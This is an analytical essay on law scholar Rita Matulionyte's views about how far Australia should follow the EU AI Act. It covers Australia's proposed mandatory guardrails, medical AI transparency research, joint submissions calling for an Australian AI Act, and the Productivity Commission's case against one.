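# Rita Matulionyte on Australian and EU approaches to AI regulation

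## Matulionyte and the two systems she compares

Rita Matulionyte is an associate professor at Macquarie University's law school in Sydney who writes on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). According to the university, she earned her doctorate in Germany in 2010, at the University of Freiburg and the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law, and has since researched and taught in Japan, Germany, Lithuania and Australia. Her subject was intellectual property, and she wrote a book about the law that applies to copyright infringement. She later led projects on governments' use of facial recognition and on explainable AI in healthcare. A conference biography from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law lists her as an expert on the Australian government's Copyright and AI Reference Group and on IT-043, the AI committee of the national standards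 body. She is also affiliated with ADM+S, the Australian Research Council's Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society.

Matulionyte has written about how far Australia should follow the European Union (EU) in regulating AI, in articles under her own name in 2024 and 2026 and in two submissions to the Australian government that she signed with others. The EU passed the AI Act, a single law for the whole economy. Australia relied on older laws and voluntary guidance, and in September 2024 proposed binding duties that it later dropped.

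### The AI Act as adopted

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has been in force since 1 August 2024. It is a horizontal law, meaning that it applies across all sectors. Nathalie Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* (2025), describes it as essentially product safety legislation. AI systems have to meet common safety rules, much as toys and medical devices do. According to Smuha, the EU adopted the Act because existing law left gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, and because legislators feared that member states would fill those gaps with diverging national rules and so split the European market. Under Article 2(1), the Act also binds companies based outside the EU, including Australian ones, if they sell AI systems there.

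The Act takes a risk-based approach, with stricter requirements for systems that could do more harm. Article 5 bans outright the use of AI to manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, to exploit weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty, or to give people social scores that lead to unjustified treatment. It also bans predicting crime from a person's profile alone, scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases, and, except for medical or safety reasons, reading emotions at work or in education. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for narrow purposes, such as finding a missing person or averting a terrorist attack, and they normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority.

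High-risk AI is lawful but heavily regulated. A system can fall into this class through the product it belongs to: Article 6(1) and Annex I cover AI in goods, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety check under EU law. It can also fall there through its use. *Annex III* lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services and benefits
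- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- courts and elections

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, unless it profiles people. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may add new uses to the list under Article 7, but only within the eight areas.

Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the "provider". Articles 9 to 15 require it to manage risks throughout the system's life, check its data, document the design, build in automatic logs, write instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy and security. Before the system goes on the market, the developer must also complete a conformity assessment under Article 43 to check that the system meets those requirements. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a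 shorter list of duties in Article 26. Article 27 also requires some deployers, mainly public bodies and private firms that provide public services, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights.

Article 50 sets lighter transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, and developers must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. General-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind chatbots, have separate rules that the EU added to its draft after the launch of ChatGPT. Article 53 requires technical documentation, compliance with EU copyright law and a public summary of the training content. For models that pose a "systemic risk", Article 55 adds evaluations, adversarial testing and the reporting of serious incidents. Other AI systems face no new requirements, apart from a general duty in Article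 4 to see that staff understand the AI they work with.

National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems (Article 70), while the Commission supervises GPAI models through its AI Office (Article 64). Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Article 99). Under the Act as adopted, the bans were to apply after six months, the GPAI rules after twelve months, and most other rules after two years, in August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products were to apply after three years. The EU has since amended the Act.

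### Australia's approach from 2019 to October 2024

Australia began with its AI Ethics Principles of 2019, which offer guidance on values but are not legally binding. General laws on privacy, consumer protection and discrimination also applied to AI, as did laws for specific sectors, such as medical devices and banking.

From 1 June to 4 August 2023 the Australian Government consulted on whether this was enough. According to its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024), almost everyone who replied wanted it to act, but they disagreed about how. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to want new ones, including an AI Act like those the EU, Canada and Korea were then preparing.

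In its interim response of January 2024, the government concluded that existing laws "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur". In legal terms, Australia had ex post rules, which give a remedy after harm, but too few ex ante rules, which require steps to prevent it. The government undertook to consider mandatory safeguards for high-risk settings and to leave low-risk uses largely alone. It had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or write a new one. In the meantime, it commissioned a voluntary standard and set up a temporary AI Expert Group. Three ADM+S professors, Kimberlee Weatherall, Nicolas Suzor and Jeannie Paterson, sat on the group, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024), which does not list Matulionyte as a member.

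Two documents followed in September 2024. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard gave all Australian organisations practical guidance without legal force. The proposals paper, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), set out similar practices as legal duties for high-risk AI and invited comment until 4 October. Under its ten mandatory guardrails, developers and deployers would have to:

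1. set up and publish an accountability process;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect their systems and control the quality and origin of data;
4. test systems before release and monitor them afterwards;
5. make meaningful human oversight possible;
6. tell people about AI decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use or its outcome;
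8. share information with other organisations in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments.

Nearly all of these have a counterpart in the EU's AI Act, and the department said it had drawn on that law and on Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The larger differences were in how Australia would define high risk and what kind of statute would contain the duties.

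The department proposed defining high-risk AI by principles, whereas the EU uses a list. An organisation would weigh the risk of harm to a person's human rights, physical or mental health or safety, and legal position or similarly important interests. It would also weigh harm to groups, including the collective rights of cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. Then it would consider how severe and widespread the harm might be. The department reasoned that a fixed list can catch harmless uses, and that principles adapt better as the technology changes. But principles leave more to each organisation's judgement, and Australia has no federal charter of rights to guide that judgement, whereas the AI Act can draw on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The department asked respondents whether they would prefer a list. It proposed applying the guardrails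 to every GPAI model, with no threshold, because nobody can foresee all of a model's uses.

It also put forward three ways to make the guardrails law.

One option is to **amend existing laws**, with each agency adding the guardrails to the laws it already administers. Businesses know these laws, and a firm in a single sector would face little duplication. But the department expected gaps and inconsistencies between sectors. Agencies could add pre-market duties only to regimes that already allow them, such as the one for medicines and medical devices.

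A single framework law would define high-risk AI and the guardrails for everyone, but its provisions would have no effect until Parliament amended other laws to refer to them. Existing regulators would enforce the result with the powers they already have, so enforcement would not be uniform even though the definitions would be.

One option was to pass an **Australian AI Act**, which would impose the guardrails directly, bind developers as well as deployers, and have an independent regulator enforce them. The department thought this option was the most consistent of the three but could overlap with other laws. To limit the overlap, sectoral law would prevail wherever it already met the same standard. This approach was closer to the Canadian bill than to the EU's law, so someone could support an Australian AI Act in 2024 without wanting to copy the EU's.

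### One case under both systems: ranking job applicants

Suppose an employer buys software that reads CVs and ranks the applicants, and a recruiter then interviews only those near the top.

In the EU this is high-risk AI, because point 4(a) of Annex III lists systems that "analyse and filter job applications" and evaluate candidates. The recruiter's involvement is unlikely to change that. In a worked example, the European Commission refuses the Article 6(3) exception to a recruitment system whose recommendations directly affect which candidates are referred to employers. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a tool may be high-risk even when a human formally decides, if its output heavily influences who advances.

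Before selling the software, the developer must therefore examine the training data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination (Article 10) and test the system against metrics set in advance (Article 9). Its instructions must state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups of people (Article 13). The recruiter must be able to understand the ranking, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, and override it (Article 14). But under Article 43(2), the developer checks its own compliance, with no outside body involved.

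The employer must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using the system on them (Article 26). An ordinary private employer does not need to carry out the fundamental rights assessment in Article 27. An employer that uses a general chatbot instead of specialist software to rank CVs may be worse off, because Article 25 treats anyone who repurposes a system for a high-risk use as its provider, with all of a provider's duties.

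As adopted, the Act applied these rules to hiring tools from August 2026. (The Australian proposals paper gives high-risk systems three years. In Smuha's account that period belongs only to AI inside regulated products.)

In Australia in October 2024, the same employer could start using the software without any of these AI-specific steps. Federal discrimination law covers age, disability, race and sex, so an applicant whom the software marked down for being a woman could have a claim. The Privacy Act 1988 governs how organisations handle personal information, including the contents of a CV, and the government was still working on reforms to make automated decisions more transparent. These laws give a careful employer reason to check its software, but they are harder to use after an applicant has been rejected. The applicant may never learn that software did the ranking, and the Australian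 Government acknowledged that people assessed by an opaque system may have little ability to understand or question the result. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources added that many existing laws were written on the assumption that a human makes the decision, that claimants face practical problems of proof, and that the duties often fall on the deployer and not the developer. As an example of biased software, the department cites an Amazon hiring program that favoured men, which the company scrapped.

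The guardrails would have moved much of the burden to the period before the first applicant was ranked. The department gave nearly the same example, classing an automated CV scanner that determines a person's suitability for a job as high-risk, unlike software that fills in payroll data from timesheets. The developer would have had to trace and evaluate its training data, test the model, explain its limits to the employer and complete a conformity assessment. The department left undecided whether the developer could do this assessment itself, as in the EU, or would need an outside assessor. The employer would have had to train the people who oversee the ranking, watch for new risks and tell applicants about the AI. It would also have had to give applicants an internal channel for complaints, which Article 26 of the AI Act does not require of deployers.

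The legal option chosen would have determined how much of this an applicant could have relied on. An Australian AI Act would have bound the software's developer directly, with a regulator to enforce it. If Parliament had only amended existing laws, the duties to test and certify before sale would have needed a regime that already allowed such rules. Discrimination law is poorly suited to this because it mostly works through claims made after the alleged discrimination.

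## Her own view in 2024: learn from the EU, but do not rely on one law

Matulionyte (2024) argued that Australia could learn much from the EU but would still need separate laws for particular industries. She made this argument in *A world-first law in Europe is targeting artificial intelligence*, a short article for the news site The Conversation, published two weeks after the AI Act came into force and shortly before Australia proposed its mandatory guardrails.

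She begins by noting that AI may boost economies and take over menial tasks, but also brings new kinds of fraud, more misinformation and surveillance, and further discrimination against already disadvantaged people. Organisations already use AI to identify people in airports and shopping malls, and increasingly use it in hiring, education and healthcare.

Her main example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. In November 2021 Angelene Falk, then Australia's Information and Privacy Commissioner, ruled that Clearview had breached privacy law by scraping people's photographs from social media. In 2024 the news site Crikey reported that the company was still collecting photos of Australians. Matulionyte says such cases show an urgent need for better regulation, and adds that AI developers have themselves asked for laws.

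The Clearview case is better evidence for stronger enforcement than for new rules. Australian law already prohibited what the company did, and the regulator applied it. The AI Act explicitly bans this kind of scraping, which leaves less room to argue about whether general privacy principles cover it. But copying that ban in Australia would not have made it easier to enforce the law against an American company.

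She calls the EU's risk-based approach "a good start" for regulating technologies as diverse as these. She does not explain why, but presumably it is because a music recommender and a facial recognition system have so little in common that identical duties would be too heavy for one or too light for the other. She also points out that the EU is not alone, as Canada was discussing a similar bill and the Council of Europe had adopted a treaty requiring AI to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

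Matulionyte writes that a single law "will never be able to address the complexities of the technology in specific industries" and that a "generic AI Act will not suffice". Her example is healthcare, where AI raises ethical and legal questions that she thinks belong in specialised healthcare laws.

The article concludes that a general AI law will not be enough on its own, but leaves open whether Australia should pass one. This conclusion is consistent with the joint call for an Australian AI Act that she signed, because a general law could operate alongside sectoral laws.

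### Her account of the AI Act

Matulionyte simplifies the Act when she refers to "prohibited high-risk systems", because the Act treats prohibited and high-risk AI as separate categories. This doesn't affect her argument, since she goes on to explain that other high-risk systems are lawful but regulated.

Her other, more important simplification is to describe AI used by government authorities, or in education and healthcare, as high-risk. The Act classes only certain uses in each area as high-risk. In education, it lists systems that decide admissions, grade students or watch for cheating in exams, so a teacher's lesson-planning tool would normally fall outside. Healthcare is not one of the eight areas in Annex III, though the annex includes a few related uses, such as emergency triage and decisions on who is eligible for public healthcare. Medical AI becomes high-risk mainly through the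 Article 6(1) rule for regulated products.

These corrections strengthen her conclusion, because if a general law covers only some medical AI, more is left to healthcare law. But they also weaken the contrast she draws, because the EU never relied on one law for medical AI. The AI Act takes its test for devices from existing product legislation, which still applies. Australia's practical choice is therefore which rules to put in a general law and which to put in healthcare law.

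### Transparency in medical AI

Healthcare is a favourable case for her claim because medicine already has a regulator that can check products before sale, whereas nobody does this for software that ranks job applicants. Her own empirical research is also in healthcare, mostly on transparency, which both the AI Act and the Australian guardrails require. The case for separate healthcare rules would be weaker if one transparency rule worked equally well in every field.

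Her early work dealt with explainability, meaning how far a system can show why it produced an output. In *Should AI-enabled medical devices be explainable?*, Matulionyte, Nolan and colleagues (2022) combined a critical analysis of the literature with an empirical study, which a shorter report, *A study on explainable AI in healthcare* (2022), describes as a pilot. They concluded that technical explainability addresses only a limited range of the problems with trust, quality and liability, and that most stakeholders needed more openness about how the maker had developed the device and checked its quality.

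*The Black Box and the Physician* used interviews and evaluation forms to study decision-support systems for cancer and multiple sclerosis. It also found that medical professionals cared far more about training data and validation methods than about a system's internal logic.

In *Transparency fallacy*, Aranovich and Matulionyte (2025) then held semi-structured interviews with 12 health professionals in Australia and New Zealand to find out what clinicians need to know and when. Most participants wanted to know that a product used AI, how it fitted into clinical work, and how to use it. They thought other details were more relevant to regulators, researchers and procurement staff. This does not quite match the concern with training data in the other studies. Perhaps clinicians want someone competent to have examined the data, but do not want to do so themselves. Macquarie University lists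 the full paper, written with Farah Magrabi, in the journal *Computer Law and Security Review* for December 2026.

The "fallacy" of the title is the belief that "simply providing more information ensures safe, ethical use". According to Aranovich and Matulionyte, clinicians often do not read labels, know little about AI, and suffer from information overload. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Twelve interviews can show that such problems exist, but not how common they are. The two researchers propose stronger regulatory oversight, better governance through professional institutions, and new ways of delivering information.

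Aranovich, a doctoral researcher at Macquarie, later presented her own three-step framework, summarised in the University of Copenhagen's *Beyond the Transparency Myth*. The framework combines information designed for clinical settings, teaching through medical education and professional guidance, and fuller regulatory disclosures that outsiders can scrutinise. Only the disclosures clearly need legislation.

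Evidence on patients' views is still preliminary. Matulionyte (2025), in *Healthcare AI*, reported on five online focus groups of five to seven Australian health consumers each. When asked about AI in general, participants almost unanimously wanted clinicians to disclose its use and seek consent, though they disagreed about whether doing so once was enough. Their answers varied more when the researchers described three specific tools.

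| Tool | What the AI does | Views on disclosure and consent | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis detection in an emergency department | Scores a patient's risk, while nurses and doctors still assess everyone | Some wanted both; some accepted its use without either | Privacy, and clinicians relying too much on the score |
| Scribe in a GP's surgery | Listens to the consultation and drafts the notes | Many wanted both, and the ability to withdraw consent at any time | Privacy, then errors |
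| Breast screening | Takes the place of one of two radiologists, with another radiologist to settle disagreements | All wanted disclosure and a chance to opt out | Accuracy, then privacy |

Participants seem to have cared more about what the AI did than about the fact that it was AI. The sepsis tool added a check in an emergency, when a patient may be too ill to consent. The screening tool replaced a human reader, and a significant number of participants, women more than men, would have opted out. They believed that two radiologists were better than one radiologist and an AI, but the focus groups did not test whether this is correct.

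Matulionyte thinks the law should require disclosure only in limited situations, such as when an AI tool acts autonomously or adds to the risk, and should not simply follow these preferences. Under the 1992 case *Rogers v Whitaker*, Australian doctors must warn patients of "material risks", meaning risks that a reasonable patient would consider significant. One could argue that AI always brings such risks, because any system may be biased or make errors. But she argues that a duty covering every use could overload or frighten patients, slow down care and expose clinicians to more legal risk. It would also treat AI differently from other automated technologies, which clinicians do not have to disclose. She still thinks health organisations should, as a matter of ethics, tell patients about AI in most cases, at least while it is new.

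Hatherley (2024), in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, rejects even the general ethical duty to disclose. Hatherley finds the arguments from risk, rights, materiality and autonomy unconvincing, and warns that mandatory disclosure could help people who misuse a system avoid accountability. The warning is also relevant to Matulionyte's position, since a clinic that has told its patients about an AI tool may feel it has done enough.

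The AI Act shows how a general rule can miss these distinctions. Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people about high-risk systems that help make decisions about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III. Emergency triage is on that list, so a hospital might have to tell patients about a sepsis score that some participants were content not to hear about. An AI that reads mammograms is normally high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is listed in Annex III, so Article 26(11) would not require the hospital to mention it, although every participant wanted to know. Other EU law, such as data protection law, may still require it. Matulionyte does not make this comparison, but it supports her claim that healthcare needs its own rules. It is not an argument against a general duty to give regulators detailed technical information, since they can use details that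 would not help a busy clinician.

Her point about treating AI like other technologies is harder to reconcile with any AI-specific legislation. But she applies it only to what clinicians must tell patients, not to developers' duties.

### Two government reviews of health law

Two Australian reviews in 2025 largely concluded that existing healthcare law could deal with AI. This supports regulating AI through sectoral law, but neither review called for the new healthcare statutes that Matulionyte's article might suggest.

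The first was the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), which reviewed federal laws on matters such as health funding, private insurance, medical records and aged care. It found that these laws could largely accommodate AI with minor amendments. Some secrecy offences, for instance, apply only if information passes to or from a "person", so someone might use an AI model to get around them. A consultation also received 69 formal written responses. Respondents widely supported guidance written for healthcare, and over 70 percent of those who answered the question wanted a dedicated Australian body to oversee AI in the sector. Asked whether there should be transparency about the use of AI in healthcare, 42 of 47 said yes and one said no.

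Medical devices were outside that review. The Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) regulates them, including software intended for purposes such as diagnosis, monitoring or treatment, whether or not it uses AI. In *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the TGA judged its framework "largely appropriate" and decided against special rules for particular types of AI. It argued that fixed requirements for each technology encourage a box-ticking attitude and may not suit later inventions.

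The TGA also compared its rules with the ten proposed guardrails and listed measures under each. The rules closely match the guardrails for developers, who must already manage risks, hold evidence that a device works, and monitor it after sale. They do less for the people affected by AI. Under the guardrail on challenging an AI system's use or outcome, the TGA cites its systems for reporting adverse events and recalling products, which protect patients collectively but do not give an individual a review of their own case. The TGA notes that several guardrails also concern the use of AI in practice, where other health bodies share responsibility.

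Clinicians and consumers in the TGA's consultation asked for more information than Aranovich and Matulionyte's interviewees did, including about the data behind a device. People who respond to consultations may be more interested in such details. The two bodies of work are also linked through Aranovich, who was an intern at the TGA in 2024 and wrote a report there on transparency in AI devices, according to the University of Copenhagen.

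Device law also has gaps. The TGA classes software that makes a prediction or prognosis as low-risk, with no independent assessment before sale, even though clinicians increasingly use such software to decide who receives treatment. It postponed any change to this, but called for an urgent review of the exemption for digital mental health tools. Its checks assume a fixed product, so nobody has yet tested them on devices that keep changing after approval. Australia cannot easily fill these gaps alone, because over 85 percent of the devices supplied there, excluding the simplest self-certified ones, enter on overseas certification, and the TGA prefers to respond to changes abroad.

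The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing saw economy-wide rules as a way to fill gaps in healthcare law. It found that people harmed by AI have some means of redress, but that harm is hard to detect and the law is hard to enforce. It therefore suggested that the mandatory guardrails could extend checks before and after sale to products outside the TGA's remit, such as AI scribes and some wearable devices. It also thought that general rules on data governance and supply-chain transparency could reduce risks to patient data. This part of the review fits least well with relying on sectoral law alone, and the government later dropped the guardrails.

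BMJ Future Health (2026) describes a similar divide beyond Australia: regulators treat diagnostic AI in radiology as a medical device, but risk scores that hospitals develop themselves and general-purpose tools in primary care often go unregulated. Of Matulionyte's three examples, device law therefore covers the screening tool most clearly.

Scribes are the hardest to classify. The health department treated them as outside device law. Four months later, the TGA reported that many of them propose diagnoses or treatments the clinician has not mentioned, which would make them medical devices, so companies could be supplying them illegally. Their developers reply that the software only summarises notes. A scribe that does only that stays outside device law, but the proposed guardrails would still have applied to any general-purpose model it is built on.

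## The joint submissions for an Australian AI Act, and the case against one

Matulionyte wrote in her article that a general AI law would not be enough on its own. Two submissions that she signed with other ADM+S researchers give more detail on what such a law should contain and what other measures it would need alongside it, though she was one of many contributors to each. *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues, 2023) responded to the government's consultation that year. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, led the work, and Matulionyte was one of 27 contributing authors. The contributors warn readers not to assume that they all agree with every comment or recommendation.

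In October 2024 she and twelve co-authors responded to the government's proposals paper on the ten guardrails. Their submission (Angus, Bailo and colleagues, 2024) has the same title as the government's paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. Only six people signed both submissions. Weatherall, who by then sat on the government's expert group, did not sign the later one.

The 2023 submission cites Matulionyte's research on copyright in AI training, police use of facial recognition, trade secrets in government software, and explainable medical devices. The passages on those subjects are the most likely to reflect her views, though the citations don't show who drafted them. The arguments about liability, risk levels and an AI Act are best attributed to the groups as a whole.

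### Why duties need liability behind them

Weatherall and colleagues gave a risk-based approach "qualified support". They accepted its main advantage, that it can prevent harm during design instead of leaving people to sue afterwards. But they argued that a duty to find and reduce risks achieves little if nothing happens to a firm that neglects it. They said the duty needs an "or what?", meaning a law that makes the firm liable for the harm and a credible threat that someone will enforce that law. They thought Australia had gaps in both, while the EU was adding its AI Act to stronger laws on matters such as data protection.

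Australia has no general federal human rights statute, and in 2023 only Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory had their own. Federal discrimination and privacy laws give people rights, but a complainant normally had to go first to the Human Rights Commission or the Information Commissioner, and both concentrate on mediation. A mediated settlement may satisfy the complainant, but it sets no precedent and may leave a faulty system running. If a system does a little harm to each of many people, a regulator may dismiss every complaint as too minor.

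Harm is also hard to prove, because an AI system can perform well in testing and then produce a single harmful output that nobody can reproduce. Firms know this, so they have less reason to prevent harms that are small, rare or widely scattered.

Weatherall and colleagues therefore wanted more people to be able to enforce the law. They suggested class actions, individual rights to sue, and standing for competitors and advocacy groups, much as Australian environmental law lets conservation groups go to court. They also raised the possibility of damages where a firm had failed to assess or reduce a risk and someone was hurt. Since a victim would struggle to prove that the failure caused the harm, the law might have to reverse the burden of proof or presume causation. They expected litigation to stay expensive and rare, and valued it mainly because the prospect of being sued would change how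 firms behave.

This is a convincing account of incentives, but the submission does not measure how often AI harms go without a remedy. Private lawsuits are also not the only way to penalise breaches, since a regulator can impose fines. The AI Act relies mostly on regulators. Article 85 lets people complain to an authority, but the Act creates no general right to compensation. In the EU, rights to compensation come from data protection and product liability law. If Australia copied the AI Act alone, it would get the EU's preventive duties and fines without the private remedies that Weatherall and colleagues thought necessary.

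They also objected to defining the scope of regulation by technology, a reservation that is harder to reconcile with an "AI Act" of any kind. They preferred to regulate activities, decisions or outcomes. Their example was Robodebt, the federal government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare debts, which harmed many people with simple, decades-old technology. A law limited to AI would not have covered it. Experience with a New South Wales government framework also suggested to them that such a law gives organisations a reason to claim that their systems are not AI.

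Matulionyte and six others returned to this point in a February 2025 submission on automated decisions by government. According to ADM+S's *Call for a more comprehensive regulatory framework for automated decision-making* (2025), they wanted standards for all technical systems, not only AI, with active monitoring and an independent oversight body.

### Who decides what is high-risk

Weatherall and colleagues explain that risk has two roles in the EU's design. Legislators first decide which uses are high-risk, and then each developer of a high-risk system has to manage that system's risks. The first step is weak because ordinary risk management looks at the nature, severity and likelihood of a harm, and these can vary a great deal within one field. A broad category can burden both software that assigns exam grades, which can change a student's future, and other software used in processing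 the results, which may matter very little.

Organisations could instead rate their own systems, but they have an incentive to rate them too low. Weatherall and colleagues suggested a compromise in which regulations would treat certain uses as high-risk by default, but an organisation could justify a lower rating in a written assessment. A named person would endorse the rating, and public bodies might have to publish theirs. The EU adopted something similar in Article 6(4) of the AI Act, which requires a developer who claims the Article 6(3) exemption for a listed system to document its reasons.

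Australia's 2023 discussion paper proposed three fixed risk levels. Low risk meant minor impacts that were limited, reversible or brief; medium risk meant high impacts that were ongoing and difficult to reverse; and high risk meant very high impacts that were systemic, irreversible or perpetual. It was unclear where a severe but brief harm belonged. Weatherall and colleagues gave the example of someone whose benefits stop by mistake. The agency can restore the payments, so the error looks reversible, but by then the person may have missed the rent and become homeless. They also noted that Australia would label some systems medium-risk that the EU treated as high-risk, and pointed to Canada's four levels as a possible improvement.

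The 2024 proposals dropped the three levels. Organisations would instead weigh the severity and extent of possible harm. This handles the homelessness example better, but the organisation making the first judgement would prefer a low rating.

### Human oversight, bans and foundation models

Both the AI Act and the guardrails require human oversight of high-risk AI. Weatherall and colleagues doubted that putting a person "in the loop" reliably improves decisions. People find it harder to monitor an automated task as it grows more complex, and in some settings, such as when a spacecraft has to avoid debris, waiting for a human can be more dangerous than acting without one.

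Human oversight can also hide faults in the system. If a court or tribunal can review only the human's final decision, it may never examine the risk score that shaped that decision. In the example of the employer who ranks CVs with software, a recruiter could treat everyone on the shortlist fairly and never see the applicants the software had wrongly placed at the bottom.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the Federal Court held that a reviewable decision required a human mental process. Weatherall and colleagues thought this let an agency disown what its computer had told a citizen. They were equally wary of blaming Robodebt on the absence of a human, because the royal commission had traced the problem to a policy that made welfare recipients disprove their debts. A human official applying that policy would have done harm too. These are not reasons to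 drop oversight, but a regulator should ask whether the overseer can detect and correct errors, which is a harder test than whether an overseer exists.

They wanted a public debate before any AI uses were prohibited, and did not propose a list like the one in Article 5 of the EU AI Act. The debate would cover mass surveillance, social scoring and technology that infers or influences mental states, and include the people most likely to be affected.

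They also doubted that a risk-based approach could simply be extended to foundation models, the large models on which other companies build their products. Risk management depends on foreseeing what may go wrong, but even experts could not predict everything the most powerful models would do. A developer may not know how customers will use its model, and those customers cannot fix the model's biases. Someone would have to collect reports of harm from users and pass them to whoever could act. At the time, the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to cover these models, while the Council, which represents the member states, preferred to regulate them later. The Act as adopted partly addresses these concerns. Article 53 requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models, and Article 55 requires reports of serious incidents for models with systemic risk.

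### What the 2024 submission asked for

By October 2024, Angus and colleagues had a concrete proposal to respond to. They thought the guardrails were "not a complete answer" to the risks of AI, but a step that Australia could take immediately. They made three recommendations.

The joint submissions proposed that Parliament put the guardrails in a horizontal AI Act. The guardrails could differ between sectors. Public bodies could face stricter standards, which might apply without a transition period. The Act could exclude some heavily regulated sectors.

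They also wanted the details to be easy to change, so ministers or agencies would use binding instruments to update the content of the guardrails, the definition of high-risk AI and which GPAI systems counted as high-risk. Either house of Parliament could strike down these "disallowable" instruments. Apparently the group expected only some GPAI to be high-risk, whereas the government had proposed applying the guardrails to all of it.

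Finally, they asked for a central AI regulator or commission. It would impose the guardrails across the public sector, draw on outside experts and keep the system up to date. It might not need to be permanent. In 2023 Weatherall and colleagues had already called for a central function with real power, and warned against relying only on an ombudsman or an advisory body that could recommend changes but not make them.

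The horizontal law, the preventive duties and the exclusion of some sectors all follow the EU, whose AI Act largely leaves cars and aircraft to their own safety laws. The proposal goes further than the EU in how the law can be updated. The European Commission can add high-risk uses within the eight areas of Annex III, subject to objection by the Parliament or the Council, but changing the main duties in Articles 9 to 15 generally requires new legislation. Under the Australian proposal, the duties could also be changed by instrument. That would be faster, but businesses would be less certain what the law will require in a few years. The proposal also has a single central body, while the EU divides enforcement between national authorities and its AI Office.

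In her article, Matulionyte argued that healthcare needs specialised law. This is compatible with the submission, under which rules would vary by sector and specialist agencies would provide guidance. Whether healthcare should have its own law in addition to the guardrails or in place of them remains open. The EU's example does not settle the question in favour of a carve-out, because the AI Act as adopted applied its high-risk requirements to many medical devices.

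None of the three recommendations would create the private rights to sue that the 2023 group had wanted. Those rights would have had to come from other reforms.

### The case against an AI Act

The Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent adviser on economic and social policy, makes the most developed argument against an Australian AI Act. Its *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024) sets out a test in stages. The government should first ask whether existing laws and regulators deal with a risk. If they do not, it should clarify or amend those laws and give the regulators enough money and training. It should make new rules only if the benefits exceed the costs, and those rules should be technology-neutral where possible. The commission concluded that this test ruled out a new AI Act for the whole economy.

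The commission's practical objections were that an AI Act would overlap with other laws and that courts would have to work out what its terms meant. A ruling on those terms in a competition case might not help much in a healthcare case. Businesses already know how courts read the older laws, so even a carefully drafted new statute could leave them less certain. The commission also rejected the argument that overworked regulators might never get round to AI, saying that governments can choose to fund them properly.

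Angus and colleagues would reduce the overlap by leaving out some regulated sectors and letting the rules vary elsewhere. Their new law would still create uncertainty, and details that can be updated might add to it. But the hiring example shows a difficulty with the commission's approach. Discrimination law already covers a biased CV scanner, so the scanner might pass the first stage of the test, even though rejected applicants may not know that they have a claim. More money for the regulator helps only if somebody discovers the problem. Parliament could amend discrimination law to require employers to check their software in advance, which the commission's second stage allows. Covering the software's developer would take a further change. The two sides could therefore agree on many reforms and still disagree about whether the preventive duties belong in one Act or in many.

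The commission's best point is that regulators should compare AI with the realistic alternative. They should judge a self-driving car against a competent human driver, for example, not against a world without accidents. A diagnostic tool may make mistakes and still improve care in a remote town that has too few doctors. Rules that ignore the alternative could keep out technology that makes people safer. Weatherall and colleagues agreed that benefits matter. They suggested that public bodies record how they weigh benefits against risks, and that someone check whether the claimed benefits are real. They also argued that AI can do harm faster and on a larger scale than was possible before. A fair comparison has to account for this, because a biased recruiter affects the applicants to one firm, while a biased product can repeat the same error for every employer that buys it.

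Businesses object most directly to the cost. The Australian Information Industry Association's *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) called an AI Act too heavy-handed and warned that small companies might lack the resources to comply. The association, which represents technology companies from start-ups to multinationals, opposed compulsory outside audits because there were no agreed professional standards for AI auditors. A year earlier, Weatherall and colleagues had made the related point that the EU relies on a network of standards and certification bodies that Australia does not have. This is a good reason not to copy the EU's assessment system unchanged. It is a weaker objection to duties that let developers check their own compliance, as the EU's Act does for hiring software.

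*Comments to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources* (2024), from the US think tank ITIF, added that companies cannot test a system usefully until the government says what the test is for in each sector, and that they will otherwise pay for generic tests that miss the real problem. The 2024 joint submission's answer would be guidance from specialist agencies, but the agencies would have to issue it before the duties took effect.

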